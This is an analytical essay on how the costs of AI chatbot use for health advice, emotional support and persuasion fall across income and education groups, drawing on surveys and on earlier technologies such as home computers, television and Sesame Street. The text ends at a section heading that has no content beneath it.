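# Who Bears the Costs of AI Persuasion and Companionship Across Social Classes

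## What the costs are and how to tell who pays them

AI chatbots are programs that answer questions and hold conversations in ordinary language. The best known, OpenAI's ChatGPT, came out in late 2022. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of US adults use a chatbot, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people. They mostly use chatbots to look things up and do tasks at work, but one adult in ten turns to one for emotional support. Companies and political campaigns now use the same technology to sell and to persuade.

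People have long worried that new technologies benefit those who are already well off and harm everyone else. Class, also called socioeconomic position, is a person's place in society by income, wealth, education and occupation. AI's costs might rise with class, fall with it, or be unrelated to it, and the pattern may differ between kinds of cost.

### Three things people do with AI

Some people use AI to get medical information. A woman receives a blood test result on a Friday evening, when her doctor's office is shut until Monday, so she asks a chatbot what the numbers mean. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, found that 19% of adults had used AI in the past year to make sense of test results or a diagnosis, and 16% to help decide whether to see a doctor. People do this mainly because it is fast. If the answer is right, she avoids a weekend of worry and perhaps a fee.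 If it is wrong, she may put off treatment she needs or pay for an appointment she doesn't.

People also confide in AI. In a survey by Elon University and The Washington Post, reported by Newsday, half of those who use chatbots for personal or emotional purposes said it makes them feel better when they are stressed. Others report serious harm. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports that a support group had collected from people who believed a chatbot had damaged their own mental health or that of someone close to them. Clinicians found descriptions of delusional beliefs in 102 of the reports. Social isolation came up in 57%, the breakdown of a relationship in 33% and the loss of a job in 17%, and four reports described a suicide. Because all the reports came from people who wanted to report harm, the percentages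 don't show how common such harm is among users, and Morrin and colleagues rule out drawing conclusions about cause. The reports also give little information about class, since the form for relatives and friends had no question about income or schooling, and the clinicians recorded only 47 of the 185 people as employed and six as unemployed.

Persuasion, including selling, is another source of costs. A couple might ask a chatbot which credit card to take, or an assistant on a shop's website might steer them to a more expensive washing machine. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* describes a May 2026 survey in which 41% of people who use AI for companionship had also asked it about their finances, and 11% had used it to think about who or what to vote for. Good advice might lead to a lower interest rate or a better-informed vote, while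 bad or self-interested advice might lead to an overpriced loan or a false belief that outlasts the conversation. A changed vote is an unusual cost because its consequences fall on everyone.

### Measuring class

Researchers can't observe class directly, so they use a stand-in. Education is convenient because, as *Issues to Consider When Measuring and Applying Socioeconomic Position Quantitatively* points out, people readily answer questions about it and it stays much the same in adulthood. Income changes from year to year, and many people dislike disclosing it. Wealth is even harder to measure. European researchers often use occupation, and *Inequalities in health* lists half a dozen competing schemes for grouping jobs.

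Education, income and wealth overlap less as measures of class than one might expect. *Socioeconomic Status in Health Research* (Braveman, Cubbin and colleagues, 2005) compared education with income in five large US health surveys. Most correlations were below 0.50, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Among adults with twelve years of schooling, mean family income was 33% lower for Black adults and 18% lower for Mexican American adults than for white adults. The differences in wealth were even larger, and in the lowest fifth of incomes, white households held on average more than 400 times the wealth of Black households.

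The choice of class measure can reverse a finding. In the same article, Mexican American adults had about 2.2 times the odds of fair or poor health that white adults had. Comparing people at the same poverty level reduced the ratio to 1.3. Comparing people with the same years of schooling instead reduced it to 0.89, meaning Mexican American adults had lower odds of fair or poor health than white adults. For ten of the 23 health indicators, the conclusion about racial gaps depended on the class measure.

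Income and education probably affect people's risks from AI in different ways. Education probably affects how well a person frames a question and whether she notices a wrong answer, while income affects how much the wrong answer harms her. A retired teacher on a small pension has more education but less income than a plumber with a thriving business and no degree, so a researcher who records only one of these measures will misclassify one of them. Income also needs adjusting for where people live. By the method that Gottfried and colleagues use, a family on $40,200 in Pine Bluff, Arkansas, is as well off as a family of the same size on $59,100 in San Francisco.

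Age, race and health insurance are also potential confounders, meaning that each is associated with both class and the outcome and can make one look like the cause of the other. Two-thirds of Americans under 30 use chatbots, against 23% of those 65 and over. Because a low-income group contains both students and pensioners, a raw comparison of income groups is partly a comparison of ages. KFF found that 30% of uninsured adults had asked AI for mental health advice, against 14% of insured adults, but it notes that younger and Hispanic adults are more likely to lack insurance. Both groups also ask AI about mental health more than older and white adults do, so the percentages alone cannot show how much of the gap is due to insurance rather than age or race.

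Insurance is also one of the ways a low income might push someone towards a chatbot and away from a therapist, so holding it constant removes part of the class effect along with the confounding. This makes sense when estimating the effect of income apart from insurance, but not when asking whether poorer people end up worse off.

### From exposure to burden

Public-health researchers have a well-worn way of taking unequal harm apart. Finn Diderichsen and colleagues developed it some 25 years ago, and Gauffin (2026), in *Who is worthy of protection?*, reviews how researchers applied it to Covid-19. People of different classes may differ in their exposure to a hazard and in their vulnerability to it once exposed. They may also differ in the social and economic consequences of falling ill, which depend on things like the type of job, insurance and social networks. For AI it helps to split the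 consequences into the loss itself and the means of absorbing it, which gives four factors:

- Exposure: the share of a group that uses AI in the way that carries the risk.
- Chance: the probability that a person who does so comes to harm.
- Loss: how large the harm is, in dollars where dollars make sense.
- Buffer: the savings, insurance, friends, professional help or knowledge that limits the damage once something goes wrong.

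A rough formula combines them, with income standing in for the buffer:

burden = exposure × chance × loss / income

Gottfried and colleagues found that 41% of lower-income and 66% of upper-income adults use chatbots. Suppose, using invented figures, that every user, rich or poor, has a 2% chance each year of losing $1,000 by following bad advice.

| | Poorer group | Richer group |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 41% | 66% |
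| Chance of harm, given exposure | 2% | 2% |
| Loss | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected loss per adult | $8.20 | $13.20 |
| Income | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| Expected loss as a share of income | 0.027% | 0.009% |

The richer group loses more dollars. It also has more victims, 132 in every 10,000 adults against 82. Yet as a share of income the burden on the poorer group is about three times heavier, because incomes differ by a factor of five while exposure differs by only 1.6 in the other direction. To even things up, richer users would have to lose about $3,100 each time, or run about three times the risk. (The incomes are approximate. Pew's upper tier starts at $155,600 for a household of three, so $150,000 falls just short of it.)

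Real data on fraud, though not specifically AI fraud, show much the same pattern. The Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026) reports that 10% of adults with incomes under $50,000 experienced fraud that did not involve a credit card, against 7% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more. Among people who lost money, the median loss before any recovery was $400 in the lower group and $600 in the higher. Multiplying rate by median gives $40 and $42. Relative to the two incomes in the example, the burden is nearly five times heavier on the poorer group, assuming that victims in both groups were equally likely to lose money. A mean would suit the formula better than a median, and the largest losses are larger among the well off. One in ten people who lost money lost at least $11,500 in the higher group and $4,750 in the lower. The higher figure is 2.4 times the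 lower, but losses would have to differ by a factor of about seven to make the burdens equal.

A cost of this kind, which takes a larger share of a poor household's resources than of a rich one's, is called regressive. The formula is a crude way to identify regressive costs, mainly because income is a weak measure of how well a household can absorb a loss. It treats two households with incomes of $30,000 the same, even if one pays the $1,000 out of savings and the other misses the rent. The Federal Reserve found that 40% of adults with incomes under $50,000 could not cover a $100 emergency from savings alone. A loss can also lead to further costs, such as overdraft fees. One in five bank customers with incomes between $25,000 and $50,000 paid an overdraft fee in the past year, compared with 6% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more. Richer people are also more likely to have a credit card,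 and credit card customers typically do not have to bear fraud losses themselves.

Dividing a loss by income works poorly or not at all for harms that are not about money, such as a lost friendship. If an hour is valued at what the person earns in it, a wasted hour is the same fraction of everyone's year, so the method itself removes any class difference in lost time. Protection against health harms is also unequal. In 2025, 38% of adults with incomes under $25,000 went without some medical care because of cost, compared with 13% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more, so poorer adults are less likely to have a doctor correct a misleading answer about a symptom.

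The formula also multiplies group averages, so it underestimates the burden if the people who use AI most heavily are also the most vulnerable to it. It leaves out benefits and describes a single moment, though exposure can shift from one class to another. Gauffin recounts that some early studies linked higher social position to earlier exposure to Covid-19, and Swedish news reports blamed middle-class infections partly on Alpine travel. By the second wave, the gap in severe illness between poorer and richer Swedes had widened considerably. Smoking was also once common among the well off, and shifted toward poorer people over decades.

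### More often, more severely, or with less to gain

People who argue that AI is worse for the poor may be making any of three separate claims: that poorer people are harmed by it more often, that the harm is more severe, or that they gain less from using it. In the worked example, poorer people are harmed less often but more severely, and the example doesn't cover gains.

To show that harm is more frequent in one class, a researcher has to define the harm, count new cases in a sample that represents the whole population, and compare the counts by class. The result can depend on whether she counts per head or per user, since in the example the poorer group has fewer victims per head but the same number per user. She also needs a comparison with similar people who did not use AI, ideally through random assignment. Depression may lead someone both to earn less and to talk to a chatbot, so without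 a comparison group the chatbot would appear to be the cause whether or not it was.

Measuring severity requires following people after the harm. If two users each lose $1,000 to the same bad recommendation, their debts, jobs and health six months later show how badly each was hurt. A survey that measures only the size of the loss will tend to make richer people look worse hit, as the Federal Reserve's medians do.

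Unequal gains from the same technology, or differential returns, are the hardest to measure, because a gain depends on what the person would have done otherwise. KFF found that among people with household incomes under $40,000 who used AI for health questions, 32% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason. A mediocre answer may help someone who would otherwise see no doctor more than an excellent answer helps someone with a good doctor. It may also do more harm, since nobody is there to catch the mistake. I know of no way to tell by reasoning which effect is larger.

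Experiments can show which classes bear the costs if researchers report results by class and enroll enough people in each class to detect a difference between them. This takes a far larger sample than detecting an average effect.

Alcohol is the clearest example of why a survey of who uses AI cannot establish any of the three claims. Boyd, Sexton and colleagues (2021), in *Causal mechanisms proposed for the alcohol harm paradox*, cite British figures in which 45% of people in the highest social group drank more than four units in a day (three for women), compared with 22% in the lowest. Yet the rate of deaths caused specifically by alcohol is 5.5 times higher among the most deprived. In one study that Boyd and colleagues review, deaths and hospital admissions due to alcohol were about three times as common in the most deprived group, and the ratio was still 2.7 after the researchers allowed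 for how much people drank, heavy drinking sessions, body weight and smoking. The explanation remains unsettled. Two studies found that drinking patterns accounted for the whole difference in alcohol-related problems, but most could explain only part of it.

The same gap exists in the evidence on AI, though AI may turn out to be nothing like alcohol. Surveys of chatbot use cover whole populations but do not measure harm, while collections of cases like the one Morrin and colleagues analysed describe harm but do not cover a defined population. Newsday reports that personal and emotional use of AI is roughly similar across education levels. That finding is about exposure, so harm could still be equal across those levels, greater among the least educated or greater among the most educated.

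## Who gained from earlier information technologies

Researchers have had decades to study how children's schooling, adults' wages and votes changed as older information technologies spread. Promoters usually expected the poor to gain most. Online education researchers Hansen and Reich recall a radio educator who promised in 1932 to bring the finest teachers to everyone, and a 1961 Ford Foundation report that expected television to give poor students better teaching than they would otherwise get. In 1970, three University of Minnesota researchers argued that more information would usually leave less educated people further behind.

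### The knowledge gap hypothesis

Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970), in *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*, proposed that when the mass media carry more information, people of higher socioeconomic status learn it faster. The gap in knowledge between them and everyone else therefore tends to grow, even if both groups learn something. They used education as their measure of class and limited the claim to public affairs and science, leaving out subjects with more specialised audiences, such as sport and gardening.

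They gave five reasons to expect a growing gap. Better-educated people read and understand more easily. They already know more, so they are more likely to notice a topic and make sense of it. They also know more people with whom to discuss it. They choose to follow the news more, and people tend to accept and remember what fits their existing beliefs. Finally, newspapers, which then carried most science and public-affairs news, catered to educated readers and dropped stories once they stopped being new, whereas advertisers repeat a message until everyone knows it.

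Their most striking evidence came from four opinion polls, taken between 1949 and 1965, that asked Americans whether people would reach the moon. Among college-educated adults, the share saying yes rose from under 20% to over 80%. Among adults with only a grade-school education, it reached 38%. The gap between the two groups grew from less than 20 points to more than 40.

These polls can't show whether the gap was permanent. If a belief eventually spreads to everyone but reaches educated people first, the gap widens and then closes. Polls that stop halfway will show only the widening. Tichenor and colleagues knew this, and had little doubt that the 1969 moon landing had convinced people of every class. But they thought such events were rare, and that newspapers usually stop covering a topic before less educated people catch up.

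In 1959 Merrill Samuelson, then a doctoral student at Stanford, gave an 11-question current events quiz to people in a community whose newspapers had been on strike for a week and in a nearby one where the daily paper was still coming out.

| Average correct answers | High-school education | College education | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers on strike | 4.07 | 4.51 | 0.44 |
| Newspaper publishing | 4.38 | 5.46 | 1.08 |

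Samuelson compared a community that had lost its newspaper to a strike with one that still had its newspaper. Taken at face value, the comparison suggests that a week of newspapers helped college-educated people answer about one more test question correctly, and people with a high-school education about a third of a question more. But the community that still had its newspaper was smaller and better off, Samuelson had only 40 people with a high-school education there, and nobody had tested either community before the strike.

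Tichenor and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 600 adults in Minneapolis and St Paul each read two science articles and said what they remembered. The sources quoted in the articles judged how accurate the answers were. If the hypothesis was right, education should have mattered more for topics that had already been on the front page several times. It did in all four comparisons, but the differences were small. The largest was in social science, where the correlation between education and accuracy was 0.28 for much-publicised topics and 0.12 for the rest. That difference is a little over one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

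Later research supports only part of the hypothesis. Hwang and Jeong's *Revisiting the Knowledge Gap Hypothesis* (2009) combined 35 years of studies and found that better-educated people did know more, but the gap did not grow over time and was no larger for heavily publicised topics. Educated people may start ahead and stay ahead without technology widening the gap.

Tichenor and colleagues suspected that television might narrow the knowledge gap, because the amount people watched depended less on their education. They called for research on this, and others eventually did it.

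### From unequal access to unequal use

When home computers and internet connections were scarce, discussions of inequality were mostly about who had them. As they spread, researchers paid more attention to what people did with them. A usage gap is a difference in what people do with a technology they all have. In 2002, the sociologist Eszter Hargittai called differences in people's online skills the "second-level digital divide."

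Philadelphia's libraries show how a usage gap can appear. Neuman and Celano (2006) recount in *The knowledge gap* that the city began to modernise 32 neighbourhood branches in 1996 with a $20 million gift. The project was meant especially to help disadvantaged children. Neuman and Celano spent five years watching how families in poor and middle-class neighbourhoods used the libraries. In a 2012 book, quoted in The Hechinger Report's *Educational technology isn't leveling the playing field*, they concluded that the technology was "un-leveling" the playing field.

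They attributed much of the difference to adults. Parents and grandparents in the richer neighbourhood sat beside young children at the computer and steered them towards educational programs, while children in the poorer neighbourhood more often had to work things out for themselves. Practical constraints mattered too. Philadelphia magazine's *Two Philly Neighborhoods, Two Libraries* describes poorer children competing for 30-minute computer slots and losing much of that time to basics such as wording a search and printing the results. Middle-class children had usually learned these things at home, where nobody limited their time.

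Neuman and Celano chose to observe children closely rather than run an experiment, as they explain in ASCD's *Save the Libraries*. They could see how children used the computers in more detail than test scores would show, but they had no comparable children whose libraries had stayed the same. So the new computers may have widened the gap between richer and poorer children, or they may have made an old gap easier to see. Poorer children may also have learned more than they would have without the computers, even if they learned less than richer children.

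### Home computers

People with a computer at home don't have to queue for a shared one or stop when their time runs out. Three groups of economists have studied how home computers affect children's schoolwork and reached different conclusions.

In Romania, the Euro 200 programme gave low-income families vouchers towards buying a computer. Ofer Malamud and Cristian Pop-Eleches compared families just below the income cutoff with families just above it, reasoning that the two groups were otherwise almost identical. According to *Home Computers and Human Capital*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, vouchers raised the chance of owning a computer by more than 50 percentage points. Children in the voucher families did better on tests of computer skills and cognitive ability but got lower grades in maths, English and Romanian.

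*Scaling the Digital Divide* (Vigdor, Ladd and Martinez, 2014) covered more than 500,000 North Carolina students in grades five to eight between 2000 and 2005. It compared the same students' test scores before and after they got a home computer, and compared areas that got high-speed internet at different times. Home computers led to small but lasting falls in reading and maths scores. Vigdor and colleagues concluded that giving every child a computer and fast internet would widen achievement gaps. Poorer children are more likely to lack a computer, so they would make up most of those getting one for the first time.

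When a working paper with these results came out in 2010, some journalists took it to mean that efforts to close the digital divide do harm. eSchool News' *Study questions digital divide efforts* (2010) questioned that reading. The results call for caution because a family that buys a computer may be changing in other ways that could affect a child's scores, such as a parent starting a new job. This is less of a problem for the comparison by date of internet arrival, since a family doesn't choose when its area gets a fast connection. The results also may not apply today, because the students' main alternatives to the home computer were those of the early 2000s.

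The Californian study has the strongest design of the three. In *Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Home Computers on Academic Achievement* (2013), Fairlie and Robinson enrolled 1,123 children in grades six to ten at 15 schools and gave free computers to a randomly chosen group. These children used computers much more than the others, but Fairlie and Robinson found no effect on grades, test scores, credits, attendance or discipline. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out even modest effects in either direction.

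Romanian children's grades fell when they got home computers, but Californian children's did not. J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, suggests that home computers were more of a novelty in Romania, where few children used them for homework and most played games. On this view, the computer took time away from schoolwork in Romania but mostly from other things in California. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

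A computer on its own did not improve poor children's school results in any of the three places. It is harder to say whether computers gave richer children an advantage, because the Romanian and Californian studies looked at families without much money or without a computer and could not compare their children's gains with those of better-off children.

Supervision may explain some of the variation. Malamud (2019) argues that children do not necessarily choose activities that build their skills, so parents have an important role in monitoring how they use technology. Monitoring takes time as well as knowledge. A parent who works evenings may know that her son should do his homework first but not be home to check. Technology that needs supervision to be useful will therefore tend to help children more when their parents have free time, unless a school or library provides the supervision.

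### Broadband at work

Adults' gains can depend on skills they already have. A Norwegian public programme had limited funding, so it brought broadband to some places earlier than others. *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad, 2015) compares firms and workers in the places that got it early with those in places that had to wait.

Broadband in firms raised the wages and productivity of skilled workers and left unskilled workers worse off. The evidence on why is more tentative, but it suggests that fast internet helped skilled workers with abstract, non-routine tasks and took over some of the routine tasks that unskilled workers did. Economists say that a technology complements a skill when it makes that skill more valuable, and substitutes for a worker when an employer can use it in her place.

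The Norwegian workers who lost out did so because of their employers' use of broadband, regardless of whether or how well they used it themselves. Surveys of who uses a technology, such as those on chatbot use, would miss this kind of harm. So would the rough formula in the previous section, which counts people as exposed only if they use the technology themselves. Teaching these workers to use the internet better might have helped some of them move to other work, but it would not have brought the routine tasks back.

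### What television replaced

Watching television takes much less skill than using a computer, so a family's education might matter less to what its children get from it. Television reached American cities in different years, and Gentzkow and Shapiro used this in *Does Television Rot Your Brain?* to measure its effect on children. They compared the later test scores of children who had television before they started school with those of children whose cities got it too late for that.

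An extra year of preschool television raised average scores by about 0.02 standard deviations. At that rate, five years would move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Gentzkow and Shapiro could rule out harm of more than about 0.03 standard deviations a year. The gains in reading and general knowledge were largest for children whose mothers had not finished high school, children from homes where English was not the main language, and non-white children. These gains were only marginally significant, so they are modest evidence that television narrowed a gap, the opposite of what the knowledge gap hypothesis predicts.

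A likely reason is that television replaced different activities in different homes. A child who otherwise heard little English heard more of it, while a child whose parents would have read to her missed something that would have helped her later test scores more. The effect of a technology can depend as much on what it displaces as on what it offers, and what it displaces often varies with class.

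Commercial television in Italy had a worse effect. Silvio Berlusconi's private network, Mediaset, reached Italian towns at different times in the early 1980s and broadcast only entertainment. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) found that people who got the channels early were more likely to vote for Berlusconi's party when he first ran for office in 1994, and the difference lasted for five elections. Heavy viewers, mostly the very young and the elderly, accounted for the difference. People exposed to the channels as children were also less cognitively sophisticated and less civic-minded as adults, which Durante and colleagues think made them more vulnerable to populist rhetoric.

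The timing of the broadcasts had little to do with what any one family wanted to watch, so comparing towns gives reasonable evidence of cause and effect. The link between weaker cognitive skills and voting for Berlusconi is less certain, because many other things affect a person between childhood and voting.

The findings that television helped American children and hurt Italian ones are consistent if the extra viewing in Italy replaced reading, homework or more demanding programmes. The American children mostly went from no television to some, while Italian children already had the state broadcaster, so commercial channels meant more viewing, with more of it light entertainment. The Italian findings are about place, age and hours of viewing, so they bear on class only to the extent that poorer or less educated families watched more. They do show that a medium can affect votes years later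 without carrying any political arguments, an effect that a study testing opinions straight after a programme would miss.

### Sesame Street

*Sesame Street* began on American public television in November 1969. Its producer, the Children's Television Workshop, wanted to teach preschool children, especially disadvantaged ones. Few young children went to nursery school at the time, and the most popular programmes for them were cartoons. The show is the best-known attempt to use a mass medium to close a class gap, and researchers have argued for half a century about whether it worked.

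The Workshop commissioned the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the organisation behind the SAT, to evaluate the first series. ETS studied 943 children, 731 of them disadvantaged. Time's *Sesame Street Report Card* reported that disadvantaged children who seldom watched gained 9%, and that the gain rose steadily to 24% among those who watched more than five times a week. The programme may have caused this pattern by teaching children, but it could also have arisen because children who were keen to learn, or whose parents were keen for them to learn, watched more.

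ETS tried to deal with this by encouraging a random selection of families to watch, but this didn't work very well because many of the other families watched too. The economist Melissa Kearney describes a better second attempt in the American Economic Association's *Learning from Sesame Street* (2019). In Winston-Salem and Los Angeles, where most low-income households could not receive the programme, the researchers gave a random group of them the equipment to do so. Their three- and four-year-olds made sizable gains in test scores, about as large as those from Head Start, the federal preschool programme for poor children.

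*Sesame Street* could teach poor children, but Cook, Appleton and colleagues argued in *Sesame Street Revisited* (1975) that it probably widened the gap between them and richer children. They re-analysed the ETS data to separate the effect of the programme from the effect of the encouragement. According to Buckingham's *Measuring and debating effectiveness*, the gains without encouragement were small or statistically insignificant and confined to a few basic skills, such as recognising letters and numbers. Ratings data also suggested that advantaged children watched more. If they did, and their parents gave them more help, they would pull further ahead in whatever the show taught well.

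This argument depends heavily on who was watching. Early ratings showed less viewing in low-income homes, but ratings of poor neighbourhoods were unreliable. The Workshop commissioned its own surveys there, and from 1971 these found that more than 90% of the available audience had seen the show and between two-thirds and three-quarters watched regularly, except where the signal was weak. Kearney cites estimates that nearly every two- to five-year-old who could receive the show watched it at some point in a six-week period. If that is right, the difference in viewing was much smaller than Cook and colleagues assumed, at least after the first year, though their point about parental help still holds.

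They had a more general objection that does not depend on the viewing figures. A programme open to everyone cannot be expected to close a gap unless poorer children use it more or learn more from each hour. ETS and the Workshop replied that closing the gap had never been the goal. Buckingham finds this implausible, because many of the Workshop's own documents state that aim. Joan Ganz Cooney, who ran the Workshop, was more candid in 1998. She said that both poor and middle-class children had improved, but the gap remained because "everyone was running faster".

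Herbert Sprigle, who ran a school in Florida, also reported that the show widened the gap. His studies are weak evidence because Robert Yin of the RAND Corporation, who also had doubts about the ETS work, found serious faults in them.

Kearney and Levine (2019), in *Early Childhood Education by Television*, used differences in television reception to study the long-term effects of *Sesame Street*. Some public television stations broadcast on VHF channels and others on UHF, which was harder to receive, so whether a child could watch depended partly on which type of channel the local station used. They linked reception in each county to later census records for hundreds of thousands of people. Children in areas with good reception were 16% less likely to fall behind the normal grade for their age, and boys gained more than girls. The estimates for later education and earnings were too imprecise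 to be conclusive.

This finding doesn't refute Cook and colleagues, because the two studies made different comparisons. Kearney and Levine compared places with good and bad reception and found that the show helped children on average. Cook and colleagues compared children of different classes to see who gained more. Children can gain on average whether the gap between classes widens or narrows. The working-paper version of Kearney and Levine's article reported larger effects for black children and in economically disadvantaged areas, which would suggest narrowing, but the published abstract singles out only boys.

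If the show helped poorer and richer children by the same proportion, the gap between them would narrow when measured as a difference but not when measured as a ratio. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of poorer children and 10% of richer ones would have fallen behind without the show. A 16% cut in each rate leaves 16.8% and 8.4%. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 8.4, but a poorer child is still twice as likely to fall behind.

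The evidence that children learn from *Sesame Street* is stronger than the evidence for any claim about class. *Effects of Sesame Street* (Mares and Pan, 2013), which the programme's producers commissioned, combined studies from 15 countries. Tech & Learning's *The Science of Sesame Street* describes the result as a move from the 50th to about the 60th percentile, across 24 studies and 10,000 children. Some of those studies compared children who chose to watch with children who didn't, so differences between their families may explain part of the gain.

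### Why online courses did less for the poor

In *What media got wrong about our Sesame Street education study*, published in The New Republic, Kearney and Levine call *Sesame Street* the first MOOC. A MOOC, or massive open online course, is free and open to anyone. When universities began to offer MOOCs in large numbers around 2012, many people hoped they would give poor students the teaching that rich students paid for.

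*Democratizing education?* (Hansen and Reich, 2015) examined 68 online courses that Harvard and MIT ran between 2012 and 2014. American participants tended to live in richer and better-educated neighbourhoods than the average US resident. The New York Times' *Online Classes Appeal More to the Affluent* reports, from data on 164,198 participants, that each extra $20,000 in a neighbourhood's median income raised the odds of taking part by 27%. At that rate, a $60,000 difference roughly doubles the odds.

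The gap grew again after registration. Among adolescents in the same course, those with a parent who had a bachelor's degree had about 1.75 times the odds of earning a certificate, according to Science Codex's *Even for free online education, socioeconomic disparities remain*. These differences were larger for adolescents and young adults than for older people, although a course could most plausibly help young people enter college or a career.

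Hansen and Reich measured who signed up and who finished, not how much anyone learned or earned as a result. A certificate might be worth more to a poor student with no other qualifications than to someone who already has a degree. But poorer students would have to gain much more per person to make up for the gaps in enrollment and completion, and nothing in these data suggests that they did.

*Sesame Street* was probably easier for poor children to benefit from because it reached almost everyone and required no registration, reading or commitment to finish. Its producers also spent heavily on reaching poor families, whereas a Harvard course mostly reached people who were already looking for one. Buckingham's *Reaching out* describes a well-funded department, led by the community organiser Evelyn Payne Davis, that promoted the show in inner cities and later among the rural poor and on Native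 American reservations.

The subject matter helped too. Three-year-olds differ in what they know, but none of them needs earlier math lessons to follow a song about the number four. There is also only so much to learn about the alphabet, so a middle-class child who already knew her letters gained little from that part of the show, while a child who didn't could catch up. An online course in computer science has no such limit, and the students who know the most at the start can usually go furthest. A similar limit may explain why the gap in belief about the moon could eventually close, since someone already certain that people have been there can't become more certain.

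Finally, the show and online courses took time from different activities. For a poor child in 1969, the show often replaced cartoons or no particular activity. Kearney and Levine argue that educational television matters most for children who do not have enriching activities all day. An adult who takes an online course gives up time she might need for paid work, children or sleep, and she has less to spare if she works two jobs.

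This comparison is partly guesswork, because the programmes differed in many ways and nobody has varied these features one at a time. Kearney doubts that any single show could now have as large an effect as *Sesame Street* did, because no programme reaches as large a share of children. In some disadvantaged neighbourhoods, nearly 90% of children watched *Sesame Street*.

Like the show, a general-purpose chatbot is easy to start using and has no course to complete. In other ways it is closer to a library computer. Users decide what to ask, so what they get depends partly on what they already know, and a child may have nobody nearby to suggest a better question. Trials of AI tutors test whether careful design can supply some of that guidance.

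## Who uses which AI systems, and for what

In the US, chatbot use rises with income. In the February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 41% of lower-income adults, 49% of middle-income adults and 66% of upper-income adults used chatbots.

Census Bureau figures show a wider gap. According to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI*, 40.2% of adults in households with incomes under $25,000 reported AI use, compared with 76.7% in households with $150,000 or more. The share also rose with schooling, from 29.6% of people who had not finished high school to 74.9% of those with a bachelor's degree. But respondents reported whether anyone in their household had used AI in the past two months, so people who have never used it count if someone they live with has. Richer households tend to have more people, which probably widens the income gap a little. The figures came out in April 2026 but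 were collected in June 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026).

### Separating income from education

People with more education usually earn more, so either income or education could explain the gap. Ford and Ford (2026), in *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists*, used 7,209 responses to the same Census survey to separate the two. AI use differed by 37 percentage points between the lowest and highest income groups, but the gap fell to 21 points among people alike in education, age, sex, race, type of area and whether they worked from home. The gap between people with no college education and those with graduate degrees shrank in the same way, from 38 points to 26. Income and education each predict AI use when the other is held constant, though income made no detectable difference below $50,000.

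Ford and Ford conclude that the divide comes from skills and schooling rather than access, so subsidised devices and broadband would do little to close it. Their results support this only in part. Above $50,000, income still mattered among people with the same education. Their data also did not include occupation, and occupation may explain much of what they attribute to schooling. They also control for working from home, which is partly a result of class, and this hides some of the difference between classes.

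The evidence is better on how people use AI once they start. Among users, income made little difference to how many of seven purposes they used AI for, except in the richest group. Users with graduate degrees, however, used AI for about 23% more purposes than users who had not been to college.

The gap is especially wide at work. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in the Federal Reserve's October 2025 household survey, workers with graduate degrees were more than four times as likely to use generative AI on the job as those with a high school diploma. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 46% of workers with a bachelor's degree used AI to interpret, translate or summarise information, compared with 16% of those with no college education. Among workers who used AI at work, three-quarters of graduates had used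 it in the past week, compared with 59% of those with no college education.

The figures so far are all American. *Who Benefits From AI* (Bailey, 2026) describes a Financial Times and Focaldata poll of American and British workers in which more than 60% of high earners used AI every day, compared with 16% of lower earners. The pattern probably isn't only American, but because the poll combines the two countries, we can't tell how large the gap is in Britain. The gap is also much larger than in the Pew survey, partly because the poll measured daily use among workers, while Pew counted anyone who ever uses a chatbot.

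### Which chatbot people use

Richer and poorer people also tend to use different products. The polling company Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 US adults in early March which AI services they had used in the past week. Epoch AI, the research group that commissioned the poll, combined it with two later polls to see how much the users of each service earned.

| Service | Adults using it weekly | Users in the combined sample | Users with household income of $100,000 or more | Users with household income under $50,000 |
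|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3% | 201 | 80% | 6% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 11% | 590 | 64% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 31% | 1,611 | 60% | 17% |
| Google Gemini | 21% | 1,105 | 56% | 20% |
| Meta AI | 8% | 359 | 37% | 32% |
| Character.AI | 1% | 39 | 33% | 47% |
| All US adults | | | 50% | 24% |

The bottom row is the baseline for all US adults, half of whom live in households with incomes of $100,000 or more. A service used equally by all income groups would also have 50% in that column. Claude's users are much richer than the population, ChatGPT's and Gemini's are somewhat richer, and Meta AI's are poorer.

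Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the share of Claude users with incomes of $100,000 or more is 75% to 84%, narrow enough to be sure that they are unusually well off. The interval for Character.AI, based on only 39 users, is 20% to 46%. Its users are probably poorer than average, but the sample is too small to show by how much.

It would be easy to conclude from the table that poorer people mostly use Meta AI, and this would be wrong. The share of an income group that uses a service can be estimated like this:

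share of group using it = share of all adults using it × (group's share of users / group's share of adults)

Among adults in households under $50,000, this gives about 22% for ChatGPT (31% × 17.2 / 24), about 11% for Meta AI and less than 1% for Claude. ChatGPT is about twice as common as Meta AI among these adults, even though its users are richer on average than Meta AI's. In households with $100,000 or more, about 37% of adults use ChatGPT, 6% Meta AI and 5% Claude. These are rough estimates, since they combine one poll's usage figures with income figures from three polls and a baseline from the Census Bureau.

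Meta puts its assistant inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so people can come across it without looking for it. Claude is better known among programmers and office workers, who tend to earn more. This could explain the difference in income between their users, but Epoch AI did not adjust for age, education or job, so we can't confirm this from its figures.

### Free and paid versions

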